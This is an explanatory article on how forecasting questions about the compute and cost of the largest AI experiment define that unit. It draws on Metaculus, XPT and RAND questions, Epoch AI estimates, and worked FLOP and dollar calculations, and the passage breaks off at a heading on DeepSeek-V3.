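# What counts as a single AI experiment in forecasting questions about compute and cost

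## What a question about the largest AI experiment asks

A forecasting question asks people to give a probability for a future event or a range for a future number. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, publishes such questions, combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction, and scores each user once the outcome is clear. Some of these questions are about how much computing work ("compute") the largest artificial intelligence (AI) experiment will use by some date, or how much money it will cost.

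The word "experiment" has no settled meaning here. A developer that releases one model has usually trained many others first, discarded some, and trained the chosen one further. Anyone who reports the experiment's size has to decide how much of this work to count, and the largest reasonable figure can be several times the smallest.

### How a question gets its answer

A question's resolution is the official decision on how it came out. The resolution criteria are the rules, written in advance, for which outcome counts as which answer, and the resolver is the person, panel or data source that applies them. On Metaculus, only administrators resolve questions, except for a few important ones for which the platform appoints a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority over the resolution. The criteria override any conflicting background text, so the words "largest AI experiment"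 in a title do very little by themselves to determine the answer.

Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract, in which forecasters who take part accept the terms by which the platform will score them. Metaculus scores nobody on a question that administrators resolve as Ambiguous or annul. They resolve a question as Ambiguous when they cannot establish what happened, because reports conflict or the expected data never appeared. They annul a question when the facts are clear but the criteria do not clearly determine an answer.

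A question about AI compute can fail in either way. If the leading developer discloses nothing and outside estimates disagree, the resolver lacks the facts and should resolve the question as Ambiguous. If the developer publishes a full account of every run but the criteria never said which runs to add together, the resolver has the facts but still can't determine the answer, and should annul the question. The resolver might instead pick one reasonable reading and score everyone by it, but this is arguably worse. A forecaster who read the question carefully and interpreted it the other way would get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the community prediction would be an average of answers to two different questions. A clarification can fix the criteria, but it also changes the terms for people who have already forecast, so it does the least harm soon after a question opens.

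Many traders lost real money in a market on the US debt at the exchange Kalshi because the detailed criteria did not match the headline question, according to the discussion of *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the Clairvoyance Test, which they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who can see the whole future could give a definite answer without asking what the author meant. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" would be hard for that person to answer definitely, because countries now seldom declare war and instead fight "special military operations."

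"How much compute will the largest AI experiment use before 2030?" fails in the same way. The clairvoyant could read the log of every chip in every data centre and still not know which of the logged work counts as one experiment. A question can also pass the test and still be unusable. A question about the exact compute of a secret training run may have a definite answer that no resolver can find, and Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. A good definition of an experiment therefore has to be both clear and checkable from evidence that somebody is likely to publish.

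### How developers train a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training repeatedly shows the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. A training run is one such process, ending in one set of weights. Restarting from a saved state after a hardware failure continues the same run.

Before training a large, expensive model, developers usually train small, cheap ones to find out which sizes, settings and designs work. A set of runs that varies these choices to compare them is called a sweep. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as size, data and compute grew. Developers can fit such a curve to results from small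 models and use it to choose the size of a large one.

The model then goes through pretraining, the large first stage of training, in which it processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During post-training, the developer then fine-tunes the model on selected examples or uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The developer typically alternates training with testing until the model meets its specification.

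In practice, the stages overlap, different companies sometimes carry out different stages, and developers continue to fine-tune a model after its release to keep it current. Nothing in the process itself marks the end of the experiment.

### Counting the compute

The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. Because totals in FLOP are enormous, some researchers use the petaflop/s-day: 10^15 operations per second, kept up for a day. A day has 24 × 3,600 = 86,400 seconds, so

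1 petaflop/s-day = 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

The unit measures an amount of computation, not a speed, even though its name includes "per second", much as a kilowatt-hour measures an amount of energy.

One of the two common ways to estimate the total for a run is to count the operations that the model's design requires. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, a language model of the standard design performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about another 4 FLOP per parameter, so Kaplan and colleagues estimate a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 200 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^11 = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 139 petaflop/s-days.

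The other method starts from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research organisation that keeps a large public database of AI models, works through the case of ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, a chip that can perform 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second at its peak. Real training never reaches the peak, so Epoch AI assumed that the chips achieved 30% of it:

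2,500 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 86,400 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives about 94 petaflop/s-days. For comparison, the largest known training run Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days.

The two methods can agree closely. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 post on the growth of training compute, applied both to AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The estimate was 0.0054 petaflop/s-days from the operations and 0.0058 from the hardware. The uncertainty is much larger when developers disclose little. Epoch AI rates its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or about 31, and it puts GPT-4 in the least certain group because that estimate relies on second-hand reports.

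### From compute to dollars

The dollar cost of a run also depends on how its chips are priced. The simplest method is to multiply the run's chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company. But large developers often own their chips or rent them on private terms, and the public price includes the cloud company's profit. The alternative is to count a share of the hardware's purchase price, plus electricity. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) calculated that share by dividing the length of the run by the working life of the chips, which it assumed was two years. If a developer buys 10,000 chips at $20,000 each, for $200 million, and trains on them for three months, the run uses an eighth of their working life and costs $25 million before electricity.

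Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, refined this by tracking how fast chips lose value, and compared the methods on real models. Rental prices gave figures about twice as high on average. For GPT-4, they estimated $40 million for the hardware share and energy, against $800 million to buy the hardware outright. Either figure could answer "what did GPT-4 cost?", and the twentyfold difference between them equals more than three years of growth at the rate they measured, 2.4 times a year since 2016.

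Neither number includes salaries. When Cottier and colleagues calculated the full cost of developing four models, staff pay and equity made up 29% to 49% of the total. A question in dollars therefore has to specify the experiment, the costing method and the kinds of expense included.

### One effort, four totals

In a hypothetical example, a developer uses 40 units of compute to train a sweep of small models. It then starts training a large model but abandons it after 30 units because the design does not work. The main run takes 100 units, and post-training before release takes another 20.

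| What counts as the experiment | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The main run alone | 100 | 100 |
| The main run and its post-training | 100 + 20 | 120 |
| The same, with the abandoned attempt | 100 + 20 + 30 | 150 |
| The same, with the sweep | 100 + 20 + 30 + 40 | 190 |

A question asking whether any experiment will exceed 140 units resolves No on the top two rows and Yes on the bottom two, even though everyone agrees on the facts about this effort.

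Published figures mostly follow the narrower readings. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the common measure as the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. That measure excludes the sweep and the failure. It gives 100 if the "final version" is the model before post-training, or 120 if it is the model after.

The spread in the example is realistic, perhaps even modest. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run in total, including trials, failures, evaluation and fine-tuning. They based this on evidence from a few large language models and Meta's computing infrastructure. The ratio in the example is 1.9.

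Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, if the widest unit counts 1.9 times as much compute as the narrowest, switching from the narrowest to the widest brings forward the date of any given compute record by about five months. Costs grow more slowly, so the same factor brings forward a cost record by closer to nine months. With a factor of 4, the shifts are about ten months for compute and nineteen months for cost.

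The choice of unit matters even where it changes the total less than errors in the compute estimates do, as is the case for models whose developers disclose little. Even Epoch AI's best class of estimates allows a factor of 3 either way. But those errors can go in either direction and shrink with disclosure, whereas a wider unit can only add compute, and no disclosure will settle which unit the question writer meant.

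### Why the record matters

Forecasters follow the largest run because compute has been a fairly good guide to capability. In 2018, OpenAI argued for tracking the compute used to train a single model, rather than the size of the biggest data centre, because it was the most likely to correspond to how powerful the best models are. The same post counted a search over 12,800 small networks as one result, so its unit was not strictly a single model. Dollar costs show how much developers are willing to spend and which of them can afford to compete. They are also used in other forecasts, such as Epoch AI's projection of how many models will pass given compute thresholds by 2030, which takes investment in the largest training run as an input.

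Policy makers have written such thresholds into law. The European Union's AI Act applies extra scrutiny to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that compute predicts risk well enough to justify either number. The essay also objects that the rules did not say how to count FLOP across the stages of training, or across several models that work together, which is a problem even if thresholds are justified. If each unit in the invented effort stands for 7 × 10^22 FLOP, the main run uses 7 × 10^24, and post-training brings the total to 8.4 × 10^24. Both figures are below the European threshold, but adding the abandoned attempt raises the total to 1.05 × 10^25, which is above it.

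### Three limits on an experiment

If a definition lets an experiment include more than one run, it needs a rule for which runs to count. Otherwise the experiment could include everything a company computes, which is a very different quantity. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A definition can use three kinds of limit, separately or in combination.

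With a time limit, only training within a stated period, such as one year, counts. If the developer in the example gave up on its first attempt two years before the main run, a one-year limit excludes that attempt's 30 units.

An architecture family is a group of models that share a design and differ only in stated respects, such as size. If an experiment is limited to one family, the sweep of small models counts as part of it when they are smaller versions of the large model, but not when the developer was comparing unrelated designs.

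An endpoint is an event after which further training no longer belongs to the experiment. One possible endpoint is the publication of the main results. Under that rule, the 20 units of post-training count only if they came before the paper, and later updates to the released model never count.

A resolver needs different information to apply each of these limits. Publication dates are usually public. The developer may describe the design of the small models in a technical report, if it writes one, but outsiders seldom learn when a company abandoned a failed run.

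## How forecasting questions have defined an AI experiment

### OpenAI's counting rules

Many questions about record AI compute derive from OpenAI's 2018 post, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. To compare systems consistently, OpenAI counted every addition and multiplication equally, regardless of numerical precision (the number of bits a chip uses for each number). It also ignored ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose answers a system combines.

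The precision rule matters because a chip can perform more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones. A developer who switches to the shorter format can therefore set a compute record with the same hardware in the same number of days. The ensemble rule comes closer to defining a single experiment. If a lab trains five networks and averages their predictions, the published result depends on all five, but a count that ignores ensembles includes at most one of them.

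OpenAI counted the search over 12,800 small networks as one result, which fits poorly with this rule. The two cases may deserve different treatment because the search was the method the researchers were testing, while an ensemble just repeats a method several times. It is still hard to justify both choices with one principle, and anyone who later wrote a question "by OpenAI's method" adopted a narrow unit with a large exception.

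### One system, dated by its announcement

In 2019 a group of forecasters met online to predict whether the trend would last. Their questions came from a branch of Metaculus devoted to AI, and were about whether there would be any two-year interval by 2024 in which the compute record grew less than twofold, eightfold or 32-fold. Before forecasting, the participants reviewed the wording of the questions and listed every clarification a clairvoyant would still need to answer them.

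One workshop participant asked whether an experiment is a single training run or the whole project to reach a goal, such as mastering Go. The answer was "Training for one particular system." A related answer limited compute to operations in training, "not architecture search or hyperparameter tuning". (Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before a run, such as how strongly each error changes the weights.) DeepMind's work on Go produced several systems, including AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. Under the workshop's rule, each is a separate experiment, and the trials that went into designing it don't count.

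This is a good short definition, and clearer than some later ones. But it excludes architecture search, while OpenAI's post, which the same answers gave as the source for the method, includes it. Excluding the search reduces the 12,800-network result to the training of whichever network the search selected. For a question about growth, mixing the two rules is worse than applying either one throughout. The growth rate comes out roughly the same whether everyone counts searches or nobody does, but if the old record includes a search and the new one leaves it out, the comparison can miss a real doubling.

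Long runs are hard to date. OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2, used 800 petaflop/s-days over ten months, so its start, finish and publication could easily fall in different years. The workshop dated an experiment by its first public announcement, so the spacing of announcements affects the outcome of questions about intervals. One forecaster worked out that avoiding any two-year interval with less than 32-fold growth would take about two and a half 32-fold jumps, or nearly 6,000-fold growth, even if developers spaced their announcements as favourably as possible. Another participant thought that developers reveal most experiments only one to three years after they happen, in which case a record dated by announcement trails well behind the real one.

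"Training for one particular system" also does not specify which operations count as training. When a system learns by playing a game, ordinary processors typically run the game while specialised chips adjust the weights. Participants thought that the ordinary processors were a negligible part of the cost for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the game StarCraft II, but that they cost about ten times as much as the specialised chips for OpenAI Five. If that is right, counting the simulated games raises the dollar cost of the same OpenAI Five training runs about elevenfold.

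The participants had only a partial answer for experiments with missing compute figures. Someone imagined one experiment that used 1 FLOP, a second that used 1.01, and a third that appeared to use 1,000, though its developers gave no number. The reply was that a rough estimate would sometimes be enough, and that otherwise the question might resolve as ambiguous or have to wait.

In January 2019, the month DeepMind announced AlphaStar, forecasters began to answer Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019). The threshold was about 6.02 × 10^23 operations, or close to 7,000 petaflop/s-days. A comment that the workshop participants consulted put AlphaStar at 28,000 petaflop/s-days, or 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have made the answer Yes. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, later used a figure of about 1.3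 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the threshold. The two estimates differ about nineteenfold. AlphaStar consisted of many agents that trained against each other, and the estimates may differ partly because they cover different numbers of agents. The community gave a 70% chance of Yes, and Metaculus resolved the question No in February 2020.

### The word "experiment" on Metaculus

In Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020), 23 forecasters predicted what Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, would say about the compute of the largest machine-learning training run before 2030 after becoming better informed. The question was to be resolved by his view because nobody could check the actual figure for a decade. It opened on 30 June 2020, and its answer was due on 26 July.

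Asking about a person's opinion instead of a distant fact gives forecasters quick feedback. But the unit then depends on what Shlegeris takes "training run" to mean, which forecasters have to guess along with everything else. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous. If its administrators followed the distinction in the platform's present guidelines, they were missing a fact needed to resolve it, such as a prediction in usable form. Under those guidelines, a dispute about the meaning of "training run" would have been grounds to annul the question.

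The next question, Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, opened on 14 January 2021 and returned to a broader term, "an AI experiment". It asked about several dates, the last at the end of 2030. The title limits the count to training, so compute used for other purposes, such as answering users, doesn't count. Because of the word "ever", the answer for each date is a running record and can't fall from one date to the next.

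Metaculus has recorded 13,500 petaflop/s-days for the first date and 31,700 for the second, or about 1.17 × 10^24 and 2.74 × 10^24 FLOP. An earlier copy of the question shows 321,000 for the first date, but that figure was almost certainly a mistake, because a running record can't drop from 321,000 to 31,700.

The community's final forecast for the first date had a median of 16,980, with half of its probability between 7,718 and 37,330. Its baseline score on Metaculus is 26.7, and a positive score means that a forecast did better than spreading probability evenly over the range. This score also fits an outcome of 13,500, near the middle of the forecast, but it would be strange if the outcome was more than eight times the upper quartile.

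The choice of unit could also make a large difference for the first date, where the forecast's upper quartile is 4.8 times its lower quartile. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, so counting all of it could move the outcome across most of the range that forecasters considered likely. For the last date, the quartiles are 7 million and 1.1 billion petaflop/s-days, a ratio of more than 150, so uncertainty about growth matters far more than the choice of unit.

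### What the 31,700 petaflop/s-days included

The second resolution probably includes the training of two models, one built on the other. In 2022 Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens. By the rule of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this took

6 × 5.4 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^11 = 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about 29,250 petaflop/s-days. The recorded answer is 8% higher. Google also took PaLM's weights that year and trained them further on mathematical and scientific text to make Minerva, a model that solves quantitative problems. The extra 8% is about what one would expect if the record holder was Minerva and the resolver added PaLM's training to Minerva's own.

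Metaculus names no model beside the figure, so this is an inference from the arithmetic. Estimates of PaLM's compute vary by more than 8%, and a slightly different method might produce 31,700 for PaLM alone. Still, Minerva seems the better explanation. If so, the resolver used cumulative training compute, which adds a derived model's training to that of the model it started from. Minerva's further training alone would come to about 2,450 petaflop/s-days, less than a fifth of the record for the first date, so Minerva could hold the record only if PaLM's training was counted too.

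An 8% difference is harmless for forecasters whose quartiles are nearly five times apart. The precedent matters more, because under the same rule a company could set a compute record by training the current record-holding model slightly further. A forecaster who read "experiment" as one training run would have no reason to expect that.

### Question 46 of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

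The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Question 46 asked forecasters for the compute cost of the "largest AI experiment", with separate answers for the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. If no authoritative source has the answer, a panel of experts decides it.

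For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a post written with the Institute, Rose Hadshar compared these with Epoch AI's figure of about $60 million for the largest training run of 2023. Epoch AI had projected that figure from a tentative $43 million estimate of GPT-4's cost, using past growth rates. Hadshar could offer only two reasons for the disagreement, access to newer research and "different question formulation".

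The wording probably explains little of the gap between the superforecasters' median and Epoch AI's figure. The XPT asked about an experiment, which is at least as large as the largest training run inside it. The XPT date was also a year later, and at the growth rates Epoch AI assumed, 34% to 91% a year, $60 million in 2023 becomes $80 million to $115 million in 2024. Both differences should have pushed the XPT figure above Epoch AI's. But the superforecasters' median was well below Epoch AI's figure, and the experts, who answered the same question, matched it.

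The gap in growth rates is even harder to explain by differences in wording. Hadshar derived growth in spending of 6.4% to 11% a year from the superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050. If a wider definition of an experiment multiplies every year's cost by the same factor, it doesn't change the growth rate. It could affect growth only if that factor changed over time, for example if developers spent a rising share of their compute on small trials.

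The forecasters' comments suggest that most of them pictured a single run anyway. One team argued that training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure" for years, and another that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, both of which are prices of individual training runs. One forecaster noted a general view that experiments longer than a few months are unwise, and thought this might cap the cost of any one of them. This informal time limit makes sense for a training run but not for a research project, which can easily last years.

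The teams also saw ways the single experiment might stop being a useful unit. One forecaster expected a shift to modular systems, built from parts that each come from a small experiment. Total spending could then rise a good deal while the largest single experiment stayed small. Another doubted that by 2050 it would be "coherent to talk about a single AI experiment", because developers would keep models for a long time and improve them in small steps. The same forecaster expected such models to produce a large fraction of the world's economic output and thought large expenditures on them would make sense. A forecaster can therefore be confident that spending on AI will be enormous but have little idea what number to give for 2050.

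Unreleased models caused another difficulty. In 2020, Cotra forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and that the developer would probably not release the resulting model. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, notes that unreleased models also count under question 46, but that the XPT forecasters did not cite this as a reason to expect higher spending. It is unclear whether they disagreed with Cotra, overlooked the point or misread the criteria. At least one team seems to have misread the criteria, since the arguments for low forecasts included the possibility that the most expensive experiments would not be public. If unreleased models count, secrecy is no reason to expect lower maximum spending, though it might lower the official answer, because a panel of experts can only estimate what it has some evidence about.

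Cotra guessed that the largest unreleased model was already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar. Multiplying the superforecasters' median by the same factor gives $70 million to $280 million. As Hadshar observes, this is still far below $1 billion, but close to the $300 million Cotra gave as a conservative forecast. Including unreleased models therefore makes a larger difference here than including development compute probably would.

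The superforecasters' median was too low however a single experiment is defined. Cottier and colleagues later put the cost of GPT-4's final training run at $40 million for energy and its share of the hardware, and OpenAI had trained that model by the time the tournament ended. Including development compute brings the total to 1.2 to 4 times that, or $48 million to $160 million. The superforecasters thought spending in 2024 would very probably stay below their 95th-percentile answers, which had a median of $70 million. GPT-4 alone exceeds that under the definitions that count more development compute.

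The 2024 part of question 46 is due for resolution, but there seems to be no public resolution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known. The AI outcomes it discusses are three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, not spending on compute. A panel resolving question 46 can estimate the price of a known run from public evidence, as Epoch AI does. But it must also decide which runs make up the experiment, and expertise in AI gives it no special authority on what the question writer meant.

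### Training runs instead of experiments

Most later questions do not use the word "experiment." Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* asks for a cost in millions of dollars for each of several years. The first year resolved at $178 million, about five times the XPT superforecasters' median for 2024. The Metaculus community's median was much closer, at $127.7 million, with an upper quartile of $213.7 million.

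Asking about a "training run" is an improvement because it excludes the sweep and the abandoned attempts, but a question in dollars still needs a costing method. Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high on average as those based on a share of the hardware's purchase price, so a run that costs $178 million by the first method might cost about $90 million by the second. The community's median lies between these figures, so the choice of method determines whether forecasters overestimated or underestimated spending.

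Some question writers now spell all of this out. One question about statements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with a deadline at the end of 2027, includes a threshold for the cost of training. A single optimisation process has to meet the threshold, so a developer can't add up small experiments to reach it. The cost is the market rental price of the chips, excluding wages, overheads and data. Only an official publication by one of the companies counts as evidence, and if none appears by the deadline, the answer is No.

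These criteria leave little doubt about how to treat the sweep but are less clear about post-training, because reinforcement learning after pretraining could be part of the same optimisation process or a second one. Because the question resolves to No by default, forecasters are also predicting whether a company will disclose its spending. If a company spent well above the threshold and said nothing, the answer would still be No. This default makes the question easy to resolve, and a careful forecaster will take it into account, but readers who see only a low probability may conclude that nobody expects such an expensive run.

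A question can fail to resolve even if it doesn't use the word "experiment". In February 2024, Metaculus opened a question about a model at the level of 10^26 FLOP. The community gave it a 90% chance, but Metaculus annulled the question in January 2025, so forecasters received no score. If the reason was a gap in the criteria, the compute threshold was less simple than it appeared.

### Epoch AI's database as the resolver

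Forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* predict the highest *estimated* computation in large training runs, so the answer is a published estimate. The true amount matters only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

The most explicit example is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). It resolves Yes for US or non-US developers if a developer in that group trains a model with at least 10^27 FLOP and publishes it by 31 May 2027. A direct statement by the developer takes precedence, and Epoch AI's estimate is used if there is none. If Epoch AI has stopped making estimates by then, the administrators will consult experts or other research organisations. Any kind of model can qualify, including an image generator or a biology model.

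The date rule sensibly prevents forecasters from gaining by waiting until a huge model is out and then forecasting 99%. When a developer releases a model without giving its compute, the administrators wait for Epoch AI's estimate. If the model qualifies, the question resolves as of the day the model was published, and later forecasts aren't scored. The rule excludes models that developers never publish, since they have no publication date. A model trained in 2026 and never released could hold the record under XPT question 46 without affecting RAND's question.

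Epoch AI tracks more than 3,700 models, from 1950 to the present. Its final-version measure leaves out sweeps and failed attempts but can include training inherited from an earlier model. The Minerva figure is an example of this, if the inference about it is right.

The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates is often larger than the differences forecasters care about. Epoch labels its estimates Confident (accurate within a factor of 3), Likely (within a factor of 10) or Speculative (within a factor of about 31). A Speculative estimate of 10^27 is therefore consistent with anything from about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^28. The RAND Forecasting Initiative disregards these ratings, so a Speculative entry just above the threshold resolves the question Yes, just as a Confident one would.

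When the question opened in September 2025, Grok 4's estimated compute was already half the threshold of 10^27. Even Epoch AI's most certain rating, Confident, allows an estimate to be off by a factor of 3, so a model with an estimate like Grok 4's might already have crossed the threshold. RAND's criteria void the question if new information shows that an earlier model had reached 10^27, so every forecast depends partly on Epoch AI not doubling an old estimate.

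Giving priority to developers' statements can make it unclear again what counts as a single experiment. Suppose a company says it pretrained a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI adds reinforcement learning and arrives at 1.1 × 10^27. The answer is No if the company's statement is taken as "the training compute of the model", but Yes if it is taken to cover only pretraining. Companies can also report too much by announcing the compute of a whole development programme, because a bigger number is better publicity. Epoch AI applies one convention to all models, as far as its information allows, while each developer picks its own.

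Using the database is probably the best option for questions of this kind, because an administrator can look up the answer in minutes and forecasters can study the whole series beforehand. The second advantage may matter more. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the XPT failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Extending a trend works only if the resolver counts the next value the same way as the earlier ones, and a single database comes closer to guaranteeing this than a panel that meets once in 2030.

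A question that relies on Epoch AI's database leaves the definition in Epoch AI's documentation, which many forecasters will never read. Epoch AI can also change its conventions or correct old entries after people have forecast, and the database can omit a model or include it without an estimate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26, but any bias in which models the database covers also affects these projections.

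The same work counts models whose compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, and projects 6 to 35 of them in the coming years. Because this cut-off depends on the largest run, revising the estimate for that one model can change whether many others count. If Epoch AI doubled its estimate for the record holder, the cut-off would also double, and models just above the old cut-off would no longer count.

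### The wordings side by side

The table gives the main wordings in order. Where a question's title is the only guide to its exclusions, the entry follows the title.

| Question | Unit | Exclusions | Date rule | Resolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop questions, 2019 | Training for one system | Architecture search, hyperparameter tuning | First public announcement | Metaculus, with rough estimates where necessary |
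| Metaculus, 2020 (Shlegeris) | Machine-learning training run | Compute outside the run | Runs before 2030 | Shlegeris's own prediction |
| Metaculus, 2021 | "AI experiment" | Compute outside training | Running record at each date | Metaculus |
| XPT question 46, 2022 | "AI experiment" | Spending on anything but compute; unreleased models count | End of 2024, 2030 and 2050 | Authoritative source, otherwise a panel of experts |
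| Metaculus, cost question | Training run | Costs outside the run | Each listed year | Metaculus |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025 | One model, by its training compute | Unpublished models | Publication by 31 May 2027 | Developer's statement, then Epoch AI, then experts |
| Company statements by end of 2027 | Single optimisation process | Groups of small experiments; wages, overheads and data | Official publication by 31 December 2027 | The companies' own publications |

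## One training run or a whole project

The wordings in that table differ mainly in how many of a developer's training jobs they add together. A job here is any single process that uses compute for training, such as the main run, one run in a sweep or one round of fine-tuning. Question writers can choose from four scopes for a released model, each of which includes everything in the one before.

### Four nested units

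The final run is the single optimisation process that turns untrained weights into the weights the developer releases or fine-tunes. For a language model, this is normally pretraining. An outsider can estimate the run's compute from the model's parameters and training tokens, or from the chip-hours used. The chip-hour estimate will be slightly higher if the developer had to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat some steps, because it includes the repeated work, while multiplying parameters by tokens counts those steps only once.

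The total for a model also includes post-training. To estimate that compute, an outsider needs chip-hours or token counts for each later stage, and reinforcement learning makes token counts harder to use. The model writes many trial answers and a program scores them before the weights change. Writing the answers takes compute but doesn't change the weights, so the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token leaves it out. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the larger reasoning model, writing trial answers took 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to that model. Resolution criteria should therefore specify whether this step counts as training.

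The development total also includes the failed attempts, small trials and sweeps that the developer ran on the way to the model. Nobody can work out this total from the released model. Calculating it requires the developer's log of jobs, with a note of which model each job was for. Even then, the total may be ambiguous, because a trial used to choose the mix of training text may serve several models.

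The project total covers every job that a developer runs to reach a stated goal, including earlier models. If the goal was to master Go, AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero belong to one project, although the 2019 workshop counted them as two experiments. To calculate the total, an outsider needs the full log for every model involved and a goal that the developer wrote down at the start. Without that written goal, anyone can enlarge the project afterwards by describing its purpose more broadly.

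In the invented example, the final run is 100 units, the model total is 120 and the development total is 190. If the developer had also spent 60 units on a weaker model for the same goal a year earlier, the project total would be 250.

### Merging jobs never lowers the record

These numbers go up at each step. Suppose every training job up to some date belongs to exactly one group. Each group is an "experiment", its size is the sum of its jobs' compute, and the record is the size of the largest group. Merging groups can raise the record or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it, because a merged group is at least as large as each group it combines.

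To prove this, let G be the largest group before the merger, and let R be its size. After the merger, some group H contains all of G's jobs and perhaps others. No job uses a negative amount of compute, so H is at least as large as G. The new record is at least the size of H, so it is at least R.

The same argument gives limits on the record. The finest possible split puts every job in a group of its own, which makes the record the largest single job. Merging everything leaves one group, whose size is the sum of all jobs. Any other grouping comes from merging single jobs, and further merging turns it into the one big group, so

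largest single job ≤ record ≤ sum of all jobs.

Suppose the 40-unit sweep in the invented effort consisted of eight 5-unit runs. Each row of this table merges some groups from the row above.

| Grouping | Sizes of the groups | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Every job alone | 100, 30, 20, and eight of 5 | 100 |
| The sweep as one group | 100, 40, 30, 20 | 100 |
| The main run joined with post-training | 120, 40, 30 | 120 |
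| The abandoned attempt joined with the sweep | 120, 70 | 120 |
| Everything together | 190 | 190 |

Two of the four mergers don't change the record because they only combine small jobs. Counting a sweep as one experiment or eight therefore doesn't affect it, as long as the whole sweep is smaller than the largest model's training run.

If a question asks whether an experiment will pass a threshold, counting more jobs as one experiment can change the answer from No to Yes, but not from Yes to No. Once a single job has passed the threshold, a forecaster can therefore be sure of Yes without knowing how the resolver will group jobs, unless the question excludes some jobs. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question excludes unpublished models, so its record could be smaller than the largest single job.

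A broader definition of an experiment can also change who holds the record. If a rival used 110 units for its final run, 5 for post-training and 20 for development, it would lead on final runs, by 110 to 100. But the first developer would lead on model totals, by 120 to 115, and on development totals, by 190 to 135.

### False growth

Merging distorts a forecast most when it happens partway through a series. Suppose the invented developer repeats exactly the same effort every year from 2021 to 2024. A database records the final run for the first two years and the development total after that, perhaps because the developer started to publish fuller accounts. The series is then 100, 100, 190, 190. The last entry is 1.9 times the first, which looks like growth of 24% a year even though the effort hasn't changed. Anyone who extends that trend to 2030 will forecast 686 units, when the right answer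 is 100 for the final run or 190 for the development total.

In general, if compute really grows by a factor g each year and the wide unit is k times the narrow one, a series that switches once over T years appears to grow by

g × k^(1/T) a year.

Growth looks faster than it is when a data series switches from counting one training run to counting the whole project. If the project's total is k times the run's, a k of 1.9 over three years of data makes real growth of fivefold a year look like 6.2-fold. Over ten years, the same switch adds less than 7% to the yearly factor. A k of 10 over three years more than doubles it. Switching from the whole project to one run makes growth look slower by the same factor.

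The mistake can also occur in a single comparison between two companies. Comparing the cost of one company's final training run with the other's whole research budget produces a false difference between them, and many people made this comparison in January 2025.

### The cost of DeepSeek-V3

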